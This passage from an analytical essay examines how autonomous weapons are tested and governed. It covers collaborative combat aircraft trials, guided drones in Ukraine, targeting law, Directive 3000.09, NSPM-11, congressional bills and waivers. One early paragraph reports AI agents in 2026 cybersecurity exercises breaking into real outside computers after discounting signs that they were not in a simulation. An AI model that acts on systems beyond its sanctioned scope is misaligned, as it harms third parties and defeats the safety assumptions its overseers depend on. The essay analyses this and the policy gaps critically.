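- In November came news that the uncrewed jets had flown in formation and practised long-range air combat with software from the company Shield AI (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).
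- By 1 December, a YFQ-42A had fired a real air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).
- Four of the aircraft are now taking part in their largest evaluation so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026).

A digital target is a sensible choice for a first shot because it lets engineers check that the missile leaves the weapons bay safely. But it doesn't test the risk of mistaking an airliner for a military target.

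AI agents made the opposite mistake in 2026, when they treated real systems as part of a test. Several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. These systems were not weapons, but the safety of the exercises depended on the assumption that the models could not reach outside systems, which neither the testers nor the models checked well enough.

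### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The most widely quoted numbers on autonomy in combat come from Ukraine. Jamming there often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last part of an attack, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. Because a person selects the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense.

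Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. An improvement is plausible because software on the drone doesn't need the link to the operator, which the enemy is jamming. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because such figures generally come from the units that use the drones and the companies that make them, and nobody has published a trial in which comparable crews attacked comparable targets with and without guidance.

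The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 on the way, and hits its targets with 45 of the remaining 60, it can correctly report a success rate of 45 percent of the drones launched or 75 percent of those that arrived.

Performance averages may also leave out unsuccessful products. TechCrunch reported that soldiers in Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. If units abandon the drones that work badly, the average performance of those still in service will rise without any drone improving.

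The larger omission is what happens to the drones that miss. A drone that loses its pilot will often crash in a field. One that has locked on to the wrong vehicle will keep flying towards it. Suppose 1 percent of unguided misses strike a bystander, compared with 10 percent of guided ones:

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 100 | 100 |
| Intended targets hit | 15 | 75 |
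| Misses | 85 | 25 |
| Bystanders struck | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| Bystanders struck per 100 intended targets hit | 5.7 | 3.3 |

In this example, guidance triples the harm per launch but reduces the harm per target destroyed by about 40 percent. The overall danger to civilians would then depend on whether the army launches fewer drones or attacks more targets. The two bystander percentages are invented because nobody publishes the real ones, and different values could reverse either result.

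### What the public record leaves out

| Case | Known failures | Known exposure | What chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Two aircraft shot down | 41,000 friendly sorties | Written rules, with a crew |
| Navy boats, 2025 | A mass stall, a capsizing and a collision | Not published | No target |
| X-62A | No interventions in the dogfights | 21 flights in the programme | The test plan |
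| YFQ-42A | One crash | About 43 flights on the new autopilot | No target |
| Guided drones in Ukraine | 20–30 percent of attacks | Not published | A pilot |

No learned component chose whom to attack in any of these cases, yet that is the use that most divides those who want more assurance, those who want more speed and those who would refuse it. Armed forces may well have better evidence in classified files. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is secret, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release even a summary about the F/A-18.

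Much of the public information comes from people with an interest in selling or defending the systems. For example, General Atomics explained its own crash, and the Navy praised its own demonstration. The public learned of the boats' problems through leaks. Successes and spectacular accidents therefore get attention, while near misses, such as the Patriot close calls of 1991, are known only through anecdotes.

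#### Civilian harm

Records of civilian harm are even worse. Overton, writing for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record such harm while it plans for autonomous targeting (Overton, 2026, *Autonomous military targeting*). For years, the ministry acknowledged only one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, a figure that outside investigators dispute.

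The same problem affects the war with Iran, in which American forces have used AI to help find targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to documented targeting errors in that war and doubts that analysts have the capacity to check the software's recommendations. The group cites a March 2026 letter in which senators pressed Hegseth about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. The group does not establish that AI caused any of the errors. To find out, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what the analyst saw and who was at the target.

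Incomplete investigation can distort an error rate in either direction. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes and 50 hit the wrong people, a true error rate of 5 percent. It investigates only the 100 strikes that drew complaints and confirms 10 mistakes. The force can divide by all 1,000 strikes and report an error rate of 1 percent, while a critic can divide by the 100 investigations and report 10 percent. A random sample of strikes would give a fairer estimate, provided that investigators could reach the sites.

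#### Disputes the record cannot settle

This record doesn't show whether learned software kills fewer bystanders than people doing the same job. Comparing the two would require error counts for both in similar conditions, and armies have published neither. The Patriot and F-16 shootdowns show that rules-based machines and pilots can both make fatal mistakes, but not which would make more.

The harm done by delay is almost as hard to measure. Patriot is unusual because its benefit is visible. Nine missiles threatened defended areas and did no damage. Even there, the useful comparison is between Patriot as the Army used it and Patriot with narrower criteria, working identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Some of those fixes would have taken years and others perhaps days. The inquiries don't show how many missiles, if any, would have got through if the Army had waited for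 them.

The cases also don't settle whether anyone could assure a weapon that uses learned recognition to select its own targets. Patriot failed in ways its operators had foreseen, which suggests neglect more than it suggests that assurance is impossible. The X-62A's trouble-free dogfights don't show that assurance is possible either, because the software never had to decide whether the other aircraft was an enemy.

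## What law and defence policy require

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 followed the rules they had, according to both inquiries. An autonomous weapon could likewise kill the wrong people after everyone involved had met every requirement, so the content of the requirements matters. As written, the Pentagon's main rule is demanding, and nobody has publicly weakened it. But the office that checks the evidence has lost about half its staff since 2025, and officials have gained new ways to set requirements aside.

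### Doubt about a target

The law of armed conflict puts duties on the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they use. Many of these duties appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain has joined. The United States has not joined it but accepts some of the rules as binding custom. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and other objects that normally have civilian uses.

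The San Remo Manual, an unofficial 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, contains similar rules. It exempts passenger ships and small coastal fishing boats from attack while they keep to those roles. If a navy doubts whether such a vessel is helping the enemy, it should presume that the vessel is not. These rules cover both the ferries in the patrol boat's strait and the fishing boat that might be laying mines there.

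None of these texts defines how much doubt is too much. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment. The Pentagon rejected such a presumption in its law of war manual until it revised the manual in 2023.

A single error rate would be a poor substitute, because the law is concerned with the particular vessel being targeted, while an error rate describes the software's performance over many vessels. Trumbull's weapon sometimes mistook school buses for armoured vehicles. A commander could have good grounds for using it in an area with few buses but not in an area with many, even though its error rates were the same in both.

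The consequences of a mistake also vary. Let p be the probability that a vessel is hostile, C the harm from firing on it if it is civilian, and M the harm from sparing it if it is hostile. Firing causes less expected harm than holding fire when

pM > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + M)

If the vessel might be a ferry with 300 people aboard, and an attack craft would kill 15 sailors, the probability that it is an attack craft has to exceed 95 percent to justify firing under the formula. If it might be a fishing boat with a crew of 5, and an attack craft would kill 45 people on a nearby warship, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A navy that followed the formula would fire on vessels that were probably civilian, which the presumption of civilian status exists to prevent. The law therefore can't be reduced to a calculation of expected harm, and a fixed percentage would ignore how many lives are at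 risk in each case.

Engineers still have to choose the threshold score at which the boat's software applies the label "hostile", so they must quantify doubt in a way that a sailor need not. They should at least record why they chose that threshold and who approved it, so that a lawyer can later compare it with the traffic the boat met.

The duty to do everything "feasible" also expands as technology improves. If a second camera or a ten-second look by a sailor could resolve the doubt in the time available, an attacker who skips that check has probably not done everything feasible. A force that buys better ways to check its targets may therefore have a duty to use them.

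### Weapons reviews

Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the protocol doesn't require it to publish its reviews.

A lawyer can review a rifle once because every later copy will behave much like the first. A boat whose developers retrain its software every month is harder to review because the navy may be using a later version than the one the lawyer approved. To decide whether anyone can aim the weapon at military targets and limit its effects, the lawyer also needs engineers to explain what the software does under stated operating conditions, which the test results may not cover.

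The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik argues for assessing military AI repeatedly instead of relying on a single review. The duty to take precautions gives his argument considerable support, because it applies to every attack and depends on what the attacker knows at the time. If an autonomous boat labelled two ferries "hostile" last week, its commander knows something that the lawyer who approved the weapon did not, and the commander cannot lawfully ignore it.

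Lawyers can't review every update from the beginning, but a force could decide in advance which events reopen a review, such as a move to a new sea, a new class of target or a rise in false labels. The patrol boats' permissions shrink under much the same conditions, so the same evidence could be used for both decisions.

### No treaty from Geneva

Campaigners have hoped for a treaty that would add specific duties about autonomous weapons to these general ones. In November 2026, a Geneva conference of the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate one. The parties will keep talking until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American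 and Russian opposition. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a mandate.

No treaty includes the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, and no international rule specifies what a test of a learned component must show. In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which calls for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment, but the principles aren't binding.

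A mandate would only have started negotiations and would not have settled how much uncertainty makes a weapon "unpredictable". Governments that want a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of a new one, so the detailed requirements will continue to come from national policy.

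### Directive 3000.09

The most detailed public policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The evidence must give "sufficient confidence" that each weapon meets three requirements. The weapon must work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. It must finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

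The directive defines failure broadly enough to include the effects of jamming, decoys and situations nobody anticipated. If the patrol boat fires on a ferry because an enemy broadcast a false identity, the developer can't excuse it by saying the software worked as designed.

The directive's glossary defines "minimise" more weakly than the word suggests, as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. This is reasonable, since a weapon could avoid all unintended engagements by never firing. But the directive sets no acceptable level, so two programmes could both comply even if one tolerated ten times as many errors as the other. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and leaves the thresholds to be set later.

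The gap matters more now that the Pentagon prefers to buy software through a fast route, the software acquisition pathway. Programmes on this route aim to give users something workable within about a year and then improve it continually. The directive's testing duties apply whichever route a programme takes. But the route's general rules cover all kinds of software and set no error limits for learned components. Unless somebody adds a limit to the requirements or the contract, testers can measure how often the boat mislabels ferries but will have no figure to compare the result with.

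#### Changes after the first tests

Programmes must keep testing after the first operational trial. They have to collect data in service, test later changes to make sure critical safety features still work, and monitor whether changes in the system's design or surroundings call for more tests. These requirements are much closer to continuous assurance than critics of one-off approval sometimes suggest.

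However, some of the wording fits conventional software better than neural networks. The directive requires tests for each new "operating state", meaning a new description of the system's status, and may also require a new trial of the whole system if the transitions between states change. Conventional software for the boat might have states such as "searching" and "tracking". Retraining the recognition software could change how it labels thousands of vessels without adding a state or changing a transition. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but only to the extent that somebody considered correct labelling a critical safety feature.

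The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials must check that reprogramming would be fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements imply that some faults will appear only in service. The directive does not specify how a programme should correct a weapon quickly and still test the corrected version properly.

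#### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must see plans for testing at the first review and results at the second, as well as legal reviews both times. Whether the patrol boat needs these approvals depends on how the navy intends to use the gun:

| Intended use | Senior review? |
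|---|---|
| A sailor selects each vessel | No |
| A sailor selects one particular flotilla, and the boat attacks its members | No |
| The boat fires by itself on craft that threaten it, and a sailor can stop it | No |
| The boat looks for any vessel of a certain class and fires by itself | Yes |

The first two uses count as semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen a specific target or target group. The third is autonomous, but the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against equipment such as boats and drones. The testing requirements apply in all four cases.

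The table is based on what the navy intends, but the risk to a ferry depends mostly on the recognition software. In the second and third uses, the boat may have to tell hostile craft from civilian ones in heavy traffic without anyone checking each identification. An exemption for self-defence makes sense on a ship under missile attack, where there is only time for an automatic response, but less sense in a strait where fishing boats regularly come close.

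The directive, the best-known American rule on autonomy in weapons, doesn't cover software that only gives advice, unless the software is part of a weapon system. An AI that recommends targets to a headquarters doesn't need the directive's tests or approvals, although its mistakes can lead to many more strikes than one boat could carry out. Such software still has to meet other Pentagon requirements.

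### The revision that was due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to respect the chain of command and to fit the administration's policy of faster AI adoption. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document suddenly at the centre of an argument about whether the government had adequate guardrails.

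By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version of the directive. It may have missed the deadline or issued a text without making it public. Congress's defence committees should know, because a law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify them of changes to the directive. The directive's 2023 text remains the latest public version, so there is no public basis for claiming that the testing duties have become stricter or looser.

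The memorandum orders officials to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment and to make the most advanced models widely available without delay, but it also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation for review. Named officials therefore have to write the methods, which qualifies Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that nobody received responsibility for assurance. However, the memorandum creates no office to apply the methods and provides no money.

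Its definition of robustness is surprisingly strict, since it requires a system to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. Most of the methods that make learned components defensible depend on keeping them within those conditions, and no trial can cover everything outside them. But the definition doesn't specify the level. A boat that went from 99 percent correct in daylight to 60 percent in a snowstorm would still have maintained some level of performance, so an official could read the requirement as either nearly impossible to meet or trivial.

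Part of what the memorandum calls assurance is a requirement that the government ensure no company can disable or alter a system on which the military depends. This provision reflects the dispute with Anthropic. A force does need its tools to be available, but availability does not make them safe, since a model that no supplier can switch off may still mislabel ferries.

The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its guidance, which had set minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses of AI in national security. Officials had 90 days to issue a replacement policy. If they missed that deadline too, some agencies had no detailed common standard for part of the autumn, although the directive's rules for weapons remained in force.

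Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. The same approach seems right for the testing section. Its main requirements would suit the patrol boat with a few additions, such as a rule on retraining and one requiring each programme to state its acceptable error rates.

### Turning the policy into law

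A directive is easy to change because the Pentagon can rewrite it itself. On 8 June, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced a bill that would put much of the policy into statute. Two days later, the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee added most of the bill's language to its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

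The committee's text would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. Its standard is almost the same as the directive's. It would require weapons to function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries and be robust enough to minimise failures. The text would therefore make the requirement for evidence harder to remove, without raising the amount a programme needs. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, for example, could no longer waive the requirement.

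Three of the additions go further than the directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and manual control, which would be difficult for undersea vehicles that cannot contact anyone for days. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A boat can easily save the image and the score it assigned, but nobody can record how a neural network reached that score in the way the word "logic" suggests. Finally, the Pentagon would have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

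The repository may be the most valuable of the three. A proper record of Patriot's close calls in 1991 might have made it harder for the Army to keep using automatic mode. The repository would still depend on units to report their own mistakes, and it would miss wrong labels that no one noticed.

Along with these limits, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. It also proposed banning their use in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

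None of this was law in early December. The House passed its own bill in July, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. Negotiators can rewrite or drop what one committee proposed, and both chambers and the president still had to approve the result. The June wording was therefore a proposal that programmes did not have to follow.

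The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has other provisions on testing, including sections on operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, test corridors for small drones, regional test hubs, and an alternative testing route for selected programmes. Another section would prohibit trainee pilots from operating the T-7, an Air Force training jet, until testing and corrective actions are complete. Congress can evidently write a firm "no use until tested" rule when it is worried about a particular aircraft. Such a rule would be harder to apply to a learned component, because testing one is never quite complete.

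### Britain's risk owners

The British policy, JSP 936, relies more on a named person's continuing judgement than on a single approval. Its rule that confidence in a system must match reliance on it implies that a risk owner who accepts a given body of evidence for ten patrol boats should ask for more before the navy sends out 500, though the policy gives no formula for how much more.

The British and American approaches differ most clearly when something changes during an operation. Suppose that on the fortieth day of a patrol the enemy begins to use captured fishing boats. Under the American directive, the navy's monitoring should reveal that the surroundings have changed and that the navy's own boats need more tests. Commanders must also use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing. A British risk owner must immediately decide whether the remaining evidence supports the commander's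 reliance on the navy's boats, and whether to explain the risk and carry on, tighten the boats' limits or stop them.

The British method should respond faster, because nobody has to wait for a trial before narrowing the boats' area, but it depends heavily on the independence of one person, the risk owner. A risk owner who reports to the admiral in charge of the strait may find it hard to withdraw boats while crewed patrols are losing sailors. Explaining the uncertainty to the whole staff helps, because a risk they have all heard about is harder to ignore, but the ferry passengers are not included in those discussions.

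JSP 936 is a policy, so ministers can revise it without a vote in Parliament. Risk owners also depend on evaluators to produce the evidence they judge, and techUK complains that Britain's evaluators are fragmented and short of resources.

### Fewer people to check the evidence

In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does much of the independent checking of weapons. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes that built the weapons would evaluate them. The military services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results.

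In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. The negotiated defence bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and on access to its annual reports, which suggests that Congress still takes an interest in it. The Senate committee's draft would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the office would need enough staff to do this.

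The cuts matter especially for learned components because several of the directive's duties after the first trial apply only "as directed by" this office. The office decides what data each programme collects in service and whether a new operating state calls for more tests. If it has no time to give these directions, the amount of testing falls even though the directive's text is unchanged.

Checking every update could take more time than an office of 46 people has. If 100 learned systems each received an update every month, and each update took one person two weeks to check, there would be 1,200 checks a year. Forty-six people who took no holidays and did nothing else could complete 1,196. In reality, the services would do most of this work, and many updates would need only an automated check. Even so, an office of that size can examine only a sample, and it should choose the sample itself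 so that programmes can't steer it away from their weakest updates.

Supporters of the cuts can reply that the office duplicated work and slowed programmes down. If two teams were examining the same results for the same purpose, removing one would do little harm. But an independent evaluator is valuable because it may disagree with the first team. Several parties handled the Nimrod's safety case, but none had both the independence and the inclination to challenge it.

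NSPM-11 places accountability for AI in the chain of command, not with external regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations discuss. Commanders should answer for the weapons they use, but they are less able to judge the evidence for those weapons. They usually have neither the hidden test data nor the time to examine it, and they may badly want the system to pass.

The administration plans to build more places to test. The memorandum calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and the defence bill would add hubs and corridors. These would relieve a bottleneck, particularly for drones. Kane and Chaudhry's concern about evaluation staff would remain, because a range can produce more data than independent evaluators have time to examine.

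### Waivers and other exceptions

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the directive's testing requirements or its separate legal review. A programme with a waiver must therefore still test its weapon, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests were good enough. That matters little for a jammer that is already well tested, but for an armed boat with three weeks of trials behind it, the review may have been the only point at which somebody outside the programme would have asked how it performs in fog.

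Little is known about how often the Pentagon uses these procedures. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no weapon had met the criteria or, as the outlet pointed out, any that did had received a waiver. In 2023, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the review is strict, lenient or hardly ever used.

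Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to notify it of waivers. This is an improvement, because legislators can now ask about patterns of waivers. But notification doesn't stop a waiver, and the public may never see the notice.

The law also doesn't address the simplest way to avoid the review, which is to classify the weapon as exempt. If the navy declares that a sailor will select each target, the patrol boat counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review or waiver, so there is nothing to report. The directive calls for officials to document such decisions before development and before fielding, and commanders may not use the boat outside the exemption without approval. Those safeguards work only if someone compares the paperwork with what happens at sea, where a sailor with 200 labels an hour may not really be selecting the targets.

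The number of exceptions outside the directive has grown in 2026, including the Barrier Removal Board's waivers and the counter-drone rules on repeat safety reviews. Each has a defensible purpose, and no public record shows that officials have used one to field an untested autonomous weapon. Together, though, they make the written standard a poor guide to the evidence behind any particular system.

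NSPM-11 contains a better model for waivers. It lets an agency keep working with a supplier the memorandum would otherwise exclude, but the exception can last no more than a year, and the agency must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The directive sets no time limit on waivers for autonomous weapons. If each waiver expired after 90 days, the navy would have to return with evidence from the first patrols, and a waiver granted for an urgent need could not become permanent by default.
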